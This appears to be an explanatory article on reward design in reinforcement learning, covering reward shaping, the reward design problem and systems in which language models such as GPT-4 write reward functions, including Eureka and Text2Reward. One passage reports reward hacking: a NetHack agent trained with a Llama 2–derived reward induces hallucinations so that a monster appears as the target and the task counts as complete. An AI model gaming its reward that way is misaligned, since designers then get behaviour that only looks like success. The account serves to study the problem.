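# Language models as reward designers in reinforcement learning, and how reward shaping can change the optimal policy

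## Reward functions, reward shaping and the reward design problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes state and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that has earned more reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play board games and control robots.

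The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that it determines the problem the agent is trying to solve, yet the algorithms run the same way whatever its source. Designers mostly write rewards by hand, with much trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have given part of that work to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can write code as well as prose. Much of the effort, human or automated, goes into reward shaping, which means writing rewards that are easier to learn from than a bare statement of the task. The danger is that such rewards may also favour different behaviour.

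### A corridor with three states

A Markov decision process (MDP) formalizes the problem an agent faces. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier states and actions to act optimally.

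As an example, consider an agent in a corridor of three cells, s0, s1 and the goal g, where the episode ends. The agent can move left or right. Moving right takes it from s0 to s1 and from s1 to g. Moving left takes it from s1 to s0, but in s0 a wall keeps it in place. Entering g earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If the agent collects rewards r0, r1, r2, …, its discounted return is r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives on the second step is worth 0.9 at the start. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two purposes for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it generally encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. Only the second purpose matters in the corridor, because with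 γ = 1 the agent could spend any number of steps moving between s0 and s1 and still collect the full reward of 1 at the end.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state or, more generally, a probability to each action in each state. The corridor has four deterministic policies. Going right in both cells earns a return of 1 from s1 and 0.9 from s0. Going right in s1 but left in s0 earns 1 from s1 but nothing from s0, because the agent walks into the wall forever. The other two policies go left in s1, so they never reach g and earn 0. An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted return from every state. Here the optimal policy is to go right in both cells, and the optimal values are V(s1) = 1 and V(s0) = 0.9. Larger problems can have several optimal policies, all with the same values.

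The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted return from taking that action once and following a given policy afterwards. When the policy that follows is optimal, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s') + γ · max over a' of Q(s', a'),

where s' is the next state, with an average over the possible next states if chance plays a part. For the corridor the equation gives:

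| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| s1 | 0.81 | 1 |

For instance, going left in s1 gives no immediate reward and puts the agent in s0, which has a value of 0.9, so the Q-value of going left is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in each row. Its behaviour therefore depends on the order of the Q-values within a row, and two reward functions with quite different Q-values can have the same optimal policy.

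### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only at one rare event. This makes learning hard, for example with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Singh and colleagues used in their experiments. Q-learning keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent first enters g, so until then the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

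An agent that picks left or right at random takes six steps on average to get from s0 to g. With n cells before the goal, the average is n(n + 1) steps, or 10,100 steps for 100 cells. The average grows much faster if a single step left sends the agent back to the start, much as a robot that drops an object may have to begin again. With 20 cells, a random agent would then take about 2.1 million steps on average.

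After the agent first reaches the goal, this basic form of the algorithm spreads the reward's effect on the estimates back through the corridor one cell at a time. If each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, the first entry into g raises the estimate for going right in s1 from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the estimate for going right in s0 at 0. That estimate rises only when the agent next moves from s0 to s1, and it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

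A dense reward gives feedback at most steps. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step from s0 to s1. The first such step now raises the estimate for going right in s0 to 0.05, before the agent has ever reached the goal. The bonus reflects the designer's guess about the route. In this case the guess is correct and the bonus is small, and going right is still the best action in both cells. Other bonuses could change which action is best. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, call shaping essential where rewards are sparse, but warn that it can bias the agent towards inferior policies. Bias here means a change in which policies are optimal, not statistical bias.

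### Adding to a reward and replacing it

"Shaping" refers to two operations. In the first, the designer keeps the original reward R and adds a shaping reward F, so the agent trains on R + F. Murphy defines the term this way, and the 0.1 for stepping from s0 to s1 is an example. Because R is still in the sum, one can ask precisely whether the policies that were optimal under R remain optimal under R + F. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that they always do for one family of shaping rewards.

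In the second operation, the designer drops R and trains the agent on a new function, called a replacement reward. A replacement for the corridor might give the agent −1 for every step that does not end in g and 0 for a step that does. The optimal values become 0 in s1 and −1 in s0, and going left is worth −1.9 in either cell. These values all differ from those under R, but going right is still the best action in both cells. A different replacement could change the best action, so the designer has to check each one.

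Researchers use the term "shaping" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* defines shaping as providing supplemental rewards on top of a natural one, yet lists "reward selection" as a synonym. Other researchers reserve "shaping reward" for additions that leave the optimal policies unchanged. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the best-known systems for writing rewards with a language model, describes the goal of reward design as a "shaped reward function" that replaces a true reward too difficult to optimise directly, rather than adding to it.

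Most rewards that language models write are replacements too. In Eureka, GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment, with any reward code removed, and writes a complete reward function for training the agent. One of the programs that Ma and colleagues print, for turning an object in a robot hand, adds terms for the object's orientation and the distance of the fingertips, and subtracts a penalty that depends on how fast the object spins. It has no term for success. But Cao and colleagues also describe systems in which the language model adds an auxiliary reward to the task's own.

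A replacement reward can still be compared with the original. Any new reward R' equals R + (R' − R), so if the designer can write R as a function of states and actions, the difference R' − R serves as F. Often, though, the designer has no such function, or has one but does not train on it, and has only a score for the finished behaviour, such as a success rate or a distance covered. This score is called the fitness. On the two-handed manipulation tasks in Eureka's tests, it was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

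### The reward design problem

Once fitness and reward are separate things, choosing a reward becomes an optimisation problem in its own right. Singh and colleagues stated it first in evolutionary terms. An animal's reward signals, such as the pleasure of eating, are not the same as its reproductive success, but evolution favours those signals under which a learning animal ends up reproducing well. In the general version a designer has a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions and a fitness function, and looks for

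R* = the reward R that maximises F(A(R)),

where A is the learning procedure, A(R) is the policy that comes out of training on R, and F is the fitness of that policy. The letter F is unfortunate, since the literature uses it both for fitness and for the shaping reward. From here on F stands for the shaping reward alone, and fitness appears as a word.

The formula is the version that Ma and colleagues adapted for language models, and it is narrower than the original. Singh and colleagues scored the agent's entire lifetime, including its early mistakes, and averaged over a range of environments. Ma and colleagues score only the policy that training produces in one environment. They also assume that the designer can learn a policy's fitness only by running it. Scoring a candidate reward therefore requires training an agent on it first. This policy training, a complete run of reinforcement learning,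 is the main unit for measuring the resources that reward design with language models requires.

An agent can achieve higher fitness when its reward differs from the fitness measure itself. Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted the time steps at which the agent was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Many of these rewards produced more fitness than the best reward that tracked hunger alone, and every one of them penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it brought any advantage. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded this state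 so highly that the agent no longer ate often enough.

The gap can be much wider. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same idea, Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave an agent a faulty model of its world and hid the location of its food. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and reached an average fitness of about 1.1 over a life of 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random reached 60.5. The best reward in the search added a bonus for doing things the agent had not done recently, and raised the average to 408.7.

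Singh and colleagues argue from this result that reward design should not always preserve the optimal policy. If the agent cannot reach that policy, because its lifetime is too short or its observations are too limited, then a guarantee about it is of limited use, and a reward that permanently changes behaviour may yield higher fitness. The argument seems right for their setting, but it depends on an extensive search that scores rewards by a fitness measure the designer trusts. For rewards that people write from intuition, the same researchers still endorse the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. A language model's first draft of a reward, full of plausible hints about how to do the task, is closer to these intuitive rewards than to the best of thousands of tested ones.

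The definition scores the policy that training produces, which may differ from the policy that is optimal under the reward. A reward with a flawed optimum can have high fitness if training stops before the agent discovers the flaw, and the score may then drop sharply with longer training or a better algorithm. Conversely, the sparse reward in a very long corridor has exactly the right optimum but may score zero because the agent never reaches g. A designer therefore needs to check both whether a new reward helps the agent learn with the algorithm and time available, and whether the behaviour it makes optimal is still the behaviour wanted.

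## Asking a language model for a reward: inputs, output forms and a first draft

To get a reward from a language model, the designer must describe the task and the environment and choose what kind of answer to request. The model can write the reward function as a program, as GPT-4 does in Eureka, judge behaviour directly, or fill in numbers in a formula that a person has written. The form of the answer determines how often the designer has to query the model and how easily a person can check the result.

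In papers from 2023 and 2024, the language model's output took four forms. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) asked the model whether the agent had behaved as the user wanted, and used the answer as the reward. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) asked which of two events in a game was better, and trained a small neural network to turn these preferences into rewards. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) had the model set the numbers in a hand-made reward template. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) asked the model for a complete program that computes the reward.

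| Form | Cost during training | Readability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | One model query per judged episode, unless stored answers cover it | The prompt is readable, but single verdicts can be hard to predict | Wrong verdicts; no credit for partial success |
| Learned from preferences | One pass through a small network per step; all model queries come earlier | Low, because the reward is a neural network | Small changes in the prompt lead to different behaviour |
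| Template | A short formula per step | High, because every term has a name and a target | The template has no term for what the task needs |
| Free code | A short program per step | High for people who read code | Plausible terms with the wrong scale or target |

The entries on cost follow from how each method works, not from timed comparisons.

### Judgements and preferences

Direct judgement suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to put into a formula. Kwon and colleagues wanted agents that negotiate in a given style, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". After each negotiation, their system sent GPT-3 a prompt containing a description of the task, the user's objective, a text version of what had happened, and a question about whether the agent had met the objective. A short hand-written program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

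For each style, the researchers gave GPT-3 three example negotiations with brief explanations. GPT-3's verdicts matched the researchers' own definition of the style 90% of the time, averaged over four styles. Agents trained on these verdicts met the definition 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the definition itself. Agents rewarded by a conventional classifier, itself trained on the same three examples, met it only 33% of the time. In a simpler game, where the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, a single example with an explanation was enough, but GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average without the explanation.

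A reward of 1 or 0 for a whole episode is still sparse. A negotiation could run to 100 steps, and the agent got no feedback on which of them had helped. Yu and colleagues point out that judging every episode also takes many queries. Kwon and colleagues avoided this in the money-splitting game by collecting GPT-3's answers for 50 proposals in advance and reusing them over 10,000 training steps. That works only where the designer can list the possible outcomes beforehand.

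Klissarov and colleagues moved all the queries to before training. They worked with NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, and which shows a short text message on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as a note that a door has opened. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages and chose the better one or neither. The researchers then trained a small network to assign a reward r to each message, on the assumption that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

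P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

For example, if a has a reward of 2 and b has a reward of 1, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula fits Llama 2's recorded choices as well as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would fit the choices equally well. The preferences therefore don't determine which events should earn zero reward. Klissarov and colleagues set all rewards below a threshold to zero, mainly to filter out noise. They also reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same episode, to stop the agent from repeatedly triggering the same rewarded event. This makes the reward depend on the episode's history, whereas in an MDP it would depend only on the present state.

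An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score. Llama 2 had favoured events that usually come before progress, such as opening doors, so the agent got useful feedback long before its score rose. However, the method relied on recorded games from agents that the researchers had already trained on the score for up to a billion steps.

The researchers also added the learned reward to a sparse one, which the agent received only for finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a particular monster, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. If it then met another monster and avoided fighting it, that monster could appear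 as the oracle, and the environment counted the task as complete.

This is reward hacking, and it came from combining the two rewards. An agent trained on the oracle reward alone never found the trick, because it lacked the survival skills gained by training on the learned reward. When the researchers reworded the prompt to Llama 2 with nearly the same meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Someone reading both prompts could hardly have predicted which one would lead to the hack.

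### Filling in a template

A template gives the designer much more control over the form of the reward. Yu and colleagues wrote a list of terms for each robot, each of which measures how far some quantity is from a target. The full reward is

R = −(w1 · e1² + w2 · e2² + …),

where each e is the gap between a quantity and its target, and each w is a weight. For a four-legged robot the quantities include the height and tilt of the torso, its speed and the position of each foot. To make the robot stand up on its hind legs, the model might set the target height to 0.65 m. With a weight of 1, a robot on all fours, whose torso is 0.3 m high, gets −0.12 from this term, and an upright robot gets 0.

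GPT-4 set the targets in two stages. It first filled in a written form about the robot's motion, with blanks for numbers and choices, and then translated the form into code that set the terms. The form helped because it made the model describe the whole movement. When the researchers skipped this stage for a drawer-opening task, GPT-4 often rewarded the open drawer but left out the term for bringing the hand to the handle. People still supplied much of the system's knowledge. The prompt included the figure of 0.65 m, and the researchers chose default weights that gave the terms similar magnitudes.

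The system reliably solved about 90% of 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a human-like hand. A baseline called Code-as-Policies, in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements instead of setting a reward, solved 50%. The baseline did well on tasks its movements covered, such as touching an object, so the gap depends partly on which movements the researchers included.

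Yu and colleagues obtained these figures with model-predictive control rather than reinforcement learning. A planner searches in a simulator for a short sequence of actions with a high reward, starts to carry it out, and plans again a moment later. Because no policy has to be trained, a user can see the result of an instruction at once and correct it. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got the robot to stand up and moonwalk. But a reward that works for a planner may not help a learning agent much. When Xie and colleagues adapted the prompt to reinforcement learning, it worked on only two of their seven tasks in the robot simulator ManiSkill2, partly because the template treats each object as a single point, which is too crude for an object like a chair.

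Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their template cannot express a reward that changes over time. The designer has to build a new template for each type of robot. The template also lacked a term for steady motion, so on a real arm the planner produced movements too fast for the hardware until the researchers added such a term by hand.

### Writing the whole program

In Text2Reward, the model writes the reward function from scratch in Python, so it can use conditions, distances to an object's whole surface, or anything else that can be coded. The designer supplies an instruction of one or two sentences and an outline of the environment. One task's instruction is to pick up a cube and lift it by 0.2 m.

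The outline lists the objects in the environment as Python classes, without the code that runs the simulation. The robot's class has entries for the position of its gripper, the angles of its joints and a function that tests whether it is holding something. The cube's class has entries for its position and velocity. Short comments give the units and shape of each piece of data. Someone who knows the simulator has to write this outline, but it can be reused for every task with the same robot and objects.

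According to the rest of the prompt, a reward for handling objects usually combines the distance between gripper and object, the gap between the object's current and desired states, and a penalty on the robot's actions. The prompt also includes advice to build the reward in stages and an instruction to explain the task before writing the function. In the "few-shot" version, the system adds one worked example, the expert-written reward for the most similar other task in a library. The "zero-shot" version has no example.

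The system then runs the program. If the program fails, for instance because GPT-4 has used a property that doesn't exist, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4 to correct the code, and repeats this until the code runs. This process doesn't catch a program that runs but rewards the wrong thing.

### One generated function, line by line

The following is a condensed version of a function that GPT-4 wrote for the cube-lifting task without an example. Here d is the distance from the gripper to the cube in metres, z is the height of the cube's centre, and h is the goal height of 0.2 m.

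```python
reward = -0.4 * d               # approach the cube
reward += 0.2 * grasped         # 1 while holding the cube, otherwise 0
reward -= 0.4 * abs(z - h)      # bring the cube to the goal height
if z >= h:
    reward += 0.1 * (z - h)     # intended to keep it there
reward -= 0.01 * norm(action)   # discourage large movements
```

The first line is the distance term, which rises from −0.2 at half a metre to 0 at the cube. Each centimetre closer adds the same reward. Designers often apply a nonlinear function to the distance d instead. In the few-shot version of this reward function, GPT-4 used 1 − tanh(5d), as the expert's reward does. The exponential e^(−5d) is not from Text2Reward, but it has a similar shape and is easier to picture. It equals 1 at the cube and falls by about 39% with every 10 cm of distance.

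| Distance d | −0.4d | 1 − tanh(5d) | e^(−5d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 m | −0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 m | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0 m | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With either curve, the agent gains most of the reward over the last 20 cm and gets almost no guidance from a metre away. The constant 5 sets the distance where guidance begins. With the straight line, the agent gains only 0.04 over the last 10 cm.

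The second line adds a bonus for grasping, which the agent receives at every step while it holds the cube. GPT-4 also made the test for a grasp stricter by lowering the maximum angle from the function's default of 85 degrees to 30.

The third line rewards lifting. Lifting the cube all the way adds less reward than grasping it, even though lifting has a weight of 0.4 and grasping only 0.2. The cube's centre starts at a height of 0.02 m and has only 0.18 m to travel, so a full lift raises the reward by 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072 per step, while grasping raises it by 0.2. A weight's effect depends on the range of the quantity it multiplies, and here one quantity is a distance in metres and the other is a yes-or-no test.

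GPT-4 commented that the next two lines maintain the cube at the goal height. At that height, they add nothing. Above it, they add 0.1 per metre while the line before subtracts 0.4, so the reward still peaks at z = 0.2. But the expert's reward for the same task counts the cube as lifted only when its centre is at 0.22 m, because it allows for half the cube's width. An agent that maximised GPT-4's reward perfectly would therefore hold the cube 2 cm too low and never succeed. This is bias in the sense used here, since the substituted reward makes a different behaviour optimal. In practice the effect may be small, because holding the cube 2 cm higher lowers the reward by only 0.006 per step, and an imperfectly trained agent could easily end up there anyway.

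The last line is the penalty. An action in this simulator consists of seven numbers between −1 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds about 0.026.

The prompt specified the general ingredients, which were a distance, a gap to the goal and an action penalty. GPT-4 chose the weights, the straight line, the angle and the bonus at every step. It also left out a separate reward for success and added all the terms together from the start, despite the prompt's recommendation to use stages. None of these choices is unreasonable, but the instruction to lift a cube doesn't determine them. Other samples contain stranger choices. In a function for opening a cabinet door, GPT-4 added 1 for every step at which the handle was at rest, including all the steps before the robot touched it.

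Adding a worked example to the prompt changes the result considerably. The few-shot function for lifting the cube gives a reward for success and rewards lifting only once the gripper holds the cube. Xie and colleagues think these clearer stages explain why few-shot rewards generally work better. GPT-4 probably copied the weights in its few-shot functions from the example in its prompt. Its function for lifting the cube gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, exactly the expert's values for moving the cube to a given position. Its function for moving the cube gives 2.25 and 0.25, exactly the expert's values for lifting it. Xie and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 can tune weights, because its function for moving the cube had different weights from the expert's and led to a higher success rate.

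### Human feedback and results

An instruction can also be too vague for any program to get right. Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, lie down, but did not specify which way up. The robot lay down, and after watching a video, the user asked for the torso to face the other way. GPT-4 rewrote the reward accordingly. The user doesn't need to understand the code to give this feedback, but each correction requires training a new policy.

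The method can also repair a reward that leaves the agent stuck. In one task, the robot had to put cube A on cube B and let go. With GPT-4's initial reward, the robot placed the cube correctly but kept holding it. This is unsurprising given the reward values. While holding the cube in place, the agent earned almost 3 per step: nearly 1 for being close to the cube, 1 for the grasp and nearly 1 for the placement. Letting go earned 5 if the cube stayed still on top, but at most 1 if it slipped, so an agent that had not yet learned to release the cube cleanly risked a lower reward by trying.

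The user wrote that the robot should release the cube after stacking it. GPT-4 then added a reward of 5 for an open grip and a penalty for holding on. The new agent sometimes succeeded, and the user asked for a denser reward to make it more reliable. After these two rounds, the success rate for few-shot rewards had risen from zero to nearly 100%. Zero-shot rewards improved much less, so the effect of feedback seems to depend on having a reasonable first draft. The evidence is thin, because there were three samples of each kind and the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

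Xie and colleagues tested the system without human feedback on 17 manipulation tasks in two simulators. On 13 of them, agents trained on a generated reward did about as well as or better than agents trained on the expert's reward, in both success rate and learning speed. If anything, the test favored the expert's reward, because the researchers had tuned the learning algorithm to it and used the same settings for the generated rewards.

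For locomotion, the researchers chose six behaviours, including a backflip for a one-legged robot and a leg wave for the Ant. No expert rewards existed for these behaviours, so the researchers watched the videos and agreed on what counted as success. Over 100 trials per behaviour, success rates ranged from 94% to 100%. These rates measure how often the robots did what the researchers had in mind, but not whether a person could have written a better reward.

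Another experiment supports free code over a template. Xie and colleagues took the experts' rewards for six tasks and removed every condition, which left a plain sum of terms like the one in Yu and colleagues' template. Agents still learned the three easier tasks about as well as with GPT-4's zero-shot rewards, but failed on the three harder ones. This suggests that for longer tasks, dividing the reward into stages matters as much as the choice of terms. It doesn't prove that conditions are indispensable, because someone who set out to write a plain sum might have chosen better terms than those that remained.

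### A first draft outside robotics

The same approach also works outside robotics. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) applied it to a simulated network of 140 satellites, in which each satellite is an agent that decides where to send a data packet next. The reward has to balance the amount of data delivered against delay.

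Their first prompt describes the routing problem and the objective but, unlike the one in Text2Reward, does not list the variables that the simulator provides, so that the model bases its proposal on what ought to matter rather than on what is available. In a second prompt, the model checks whether each proposed variable is in the simulator or could be derived from others that are. If any are missing, it lists them and requests a new proposal. This takes extra queries, but it may lead to ideas that the model would not have proposed from a fixed list of variables.

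The reward that Claude Opus 4.6 eventually produced differs in structure from the expert's. The expert's reward scores the chosen satellite on its own, mainly by the distance gained and the waiting time there. Claude's reward depends on how the chosen satellite ranks against the others within reach, and it penalises every hop, as well as sending a packet back and forth. In the final test, agents trained on Claude's reward delivered 1,410 megabits per second, against 1,452 for the expert's, and had a slightly shorter delay. Both differences are well within the variation between runs. Agents trained on a reward from GPT-5.4 did somewhat worse, at 1,324 megabits per second.

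These results are for revised rewards. With both models, the first draft led to less data being delivered in a short trial than the expert's reward did, and the system did not beat the expert's reward until the third attempt.

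## Improving the reward by training, scoring and revising

You can rarely tell whether a reward function will work by reading it. In one search, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, and all of them passed automatic code checks. An agent trained on the best one succeeded in 89% of test episodes, while an agent trained on the worst never succeeded. Most systems therefore use the language model in a loop. The model proposes candidate rewards, and the system checks that the code runs, trains a policy under each candidate, scores the policies and selects a candidate to keep. The system then gives the results to the model, which revises the reward for the next round.

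The button example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They expressed 14 published methods as settings of one shared program, BIRD, which makes it easy to see where the methods differ. The check, for instance, is often just a test for coding errors. A method called CARD also stores recordings of earlier attempts at the task and skips training for any new reward that fails to rank the successful attempts above the failed ones.

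Methods also differ in how they score a trained policy. Supervised methods use a measure that comes with the task, such as the success rate, while unsupervised methods work without one. RDA, an unsupervised method, uses a vision-language model to judge how completely the agent did each part of the task, based on still images of its behaviour.

### Eureka's search

Eureka set the pattern for many later systems. A script extracts only the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations, which shows GPT-4 what variables exist and how the simulator calculates them. The prompt also contains a task description, often a single sentence, and general advice on writing reward code, but no template or worked example.

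GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from this prompt. Some crash, but all 16 are unlikely to. If each had an even chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only one round out of 65,536 on average. Ma and colleagues found at least one working reward function among the first 16 in every environment they tried.

Eureka then trains one policy under each working candidate, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measures the policy's fitness. The candidate with the highest fitness goes back into the prompt with a report on its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. Each search lasts five rounds and produces 80 candidates. Because a search can get stuck on a mediocre design, Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task and kept the best reward, which meant training up to 400 policies per task.

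The prompt contains only the most recent winner and its report. Even if all 16 revisions are worse than the reward they came from, the next round builds on the best of the 16. Eureka separately records the best reward from the whole search and returns it at the end, so a bad round does not replace a better earlier reward.

### The report on each component

Fitness measures how good a reward was but doesn't show GPT-4 which part of it to change. Eureka therefore requires every reward program to return the value of each named component along with the total. During training, Eureka records the fitness and each component's average value at regular intervals, then includes them in the next prompt.

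The prompt also gives some rules of thumb for reading them. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changes during training, the agent is failing to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down.

One of the published examples is a humanoid robot that has to run as fast as possible. GPT-4's reward in the second round was e^v + e^h, where v is the forward speed and h the height of the torso. The report included these values:

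| | Start | 3rd reading | 5th reading | 7th reading | 10th reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component, e^v | 1.05 | 30.09 | 101.08 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture component, e^h | 3.26 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Fitness (forward speed) | −0.05 | 2.31 | 3.20 | 3.52 | 3.67 |

The posture component had hardly changed, so GPT-4 rewrote the two terms as e^(v/5) and e^(h/10) and added a penalty for energetic movements. At 5 m/s, running 0.1 m/s faster had raised the reward about 45 times as much as holding the torso 10 cm higher. With the new terms, it raised the reward about five times as much. The best fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

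In another example, GPT-4's explanation of its change was wrong, and the score rose anyway. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the first reward had a single component for the orientation. GPT-4 decided to add a penalty for spinning the object too fast. With ω for the speed of the spin, it wrote

penalty = e^(−10(ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise.

This penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold, but it drops to 0.007 at ω = 5.5 and is near zero for very fast spins. The code therefore penalizes moderate spins but applies almost no penalty to fast ones.

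The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successive targets reached. This may have been luck, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search. In later tests on the same task in *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), scores from repeated trainings on a single reward typically had a standard deviation of about 1. Selection by fitness keeps rewards that score well, even if some of their terms work for unintended reasons or do nothing.

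### Eureka against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a fast physics simulator, and 20 involved a pair of robot hands. The expert rewards were those written by the researchers who created the tasks. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised these rewards, because the tasks were released around or after the end of its training data.

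According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it still matched or beat the expert reward on most of the Isaac tasks.

The other headline result is an average gain of 52%. Fitness has different units in different tasks, so Ma and colleagues converted it to a normalised score:

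score = (fitness with the new reward − fitness with the sparse reward) / |fitness with the expert reward − fitness with the sparse reward|.

Here the "sparse reward" is the fitness measure used as the training reward. A score of 0 means that the new reward did no better than the sparse reward, and a score of 1 means that it matched the expert's. When Gao and colleagues ran Eureka with a newer model on the object-turning task, fitness was 0.04 with the sparse reward, 8.56 with the expert's and 12.27 with Eureka's, so the score was (12.27 − 0.04) / (8.56 − 0.04) = 1.44.

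The score becomes erratic when the expert's reward performs badly. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, the same tests gave 0.04 for the sparse reward and 0.11 for the expert's. Eureka reached 0.52, which gives it a score of 6.9 even though it still failed about half the time. One of Ma and colleagues' own rewards for the cabinet scored 11.98. To limit the effect of such outliers, they set every score above 3 to 3 and every negative score to 0 before averaging over the 29 tasks. The 52% gain is the average after this step, and a different upper limit would have changed it.

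Ma and colleagues also tested the method without the component report, so that GPT-4 saw only the fitness at each reading. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks was 28.6% lower, and the loss was greatest for the most complex robots. This figure averages all the searches on a task, whereas the main results use only the best search, so the loss in the final reward may be smaller.

In another test, two rounds of 16 candidates led to better results than a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first drafts did. Revision mattered because Eureka's first-round rewards were, on average, worse than the experts' and overtook them only in later rounds.

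The comparison with the experts was uneven in two ways. The learning algorithm's settings favoured the experts, because the creators of the tasks had tuned them to make the human rewards work, and Ma and colleagues left them unchanged. The selection favoured Eureka, because it chose each reward from hundreds of candidates by the same fitness that Ma and colleagues later used to evaluate the result. The experts' rewards were not selected this way in the study, and the experts may have cared about qualities that the fitness leaves out, such as smooth movement.

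Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each winning reward to obtain the final figures. This removes most of the effect of a single lucky run, but Eureka still has the advantage of having chosen its rewards by the same measure used in the test. The results are good evidence that, with a fast simulator and a trusted fitness measure, an automated search can find rewards that score higher than an expert's published one. They don't show how well an expert would have done with 400 policy trainings and the same reports.

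An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that Eureka finds better rewards when it starts from an expert's reward. On several two-handed tasks, the results beat both the expert's reward and the ordinary Eureka search every time. On a task where the hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%.

The report on the expert's reward shows a likely cause. The reward's term for bringing the spout to the bucket applied only when the combined distance from each hand's fingertips to the handles was below 0.7. The left hand's average was 0.88, so the agent rarely received this term. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

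Eureka's rewards were often quite different from the experts'. On the Isaac tasks, the two were mostly weakly correlated over the steps of a training run. For the cabinet, the reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's, so it tended to be high when the expert's was low.

Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen between its fingers, which Ma and colleagues say nobody had achieved before. The reward alone was not enough. The agent first had to learn to turn the pen to random orientations and then train on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. An agent trained only on the sequence couldn't complete a single turn.

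Finally, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic report with comments from a person who watched the humanoid run. When they showed 20 students videos of this robot and the one that Eureka had trained for speed alone, a large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran slightly slower but more steadily. Eureka can optimize only what the fitness function measures, and the students cared about more than speed.

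### Keeping more than one candidate

Eureka uses a greedy search that always continues from the best candidate of the last round and discards the rest, so a good idea in a low-scoring reward is lost. Later systems keep more of the search history.

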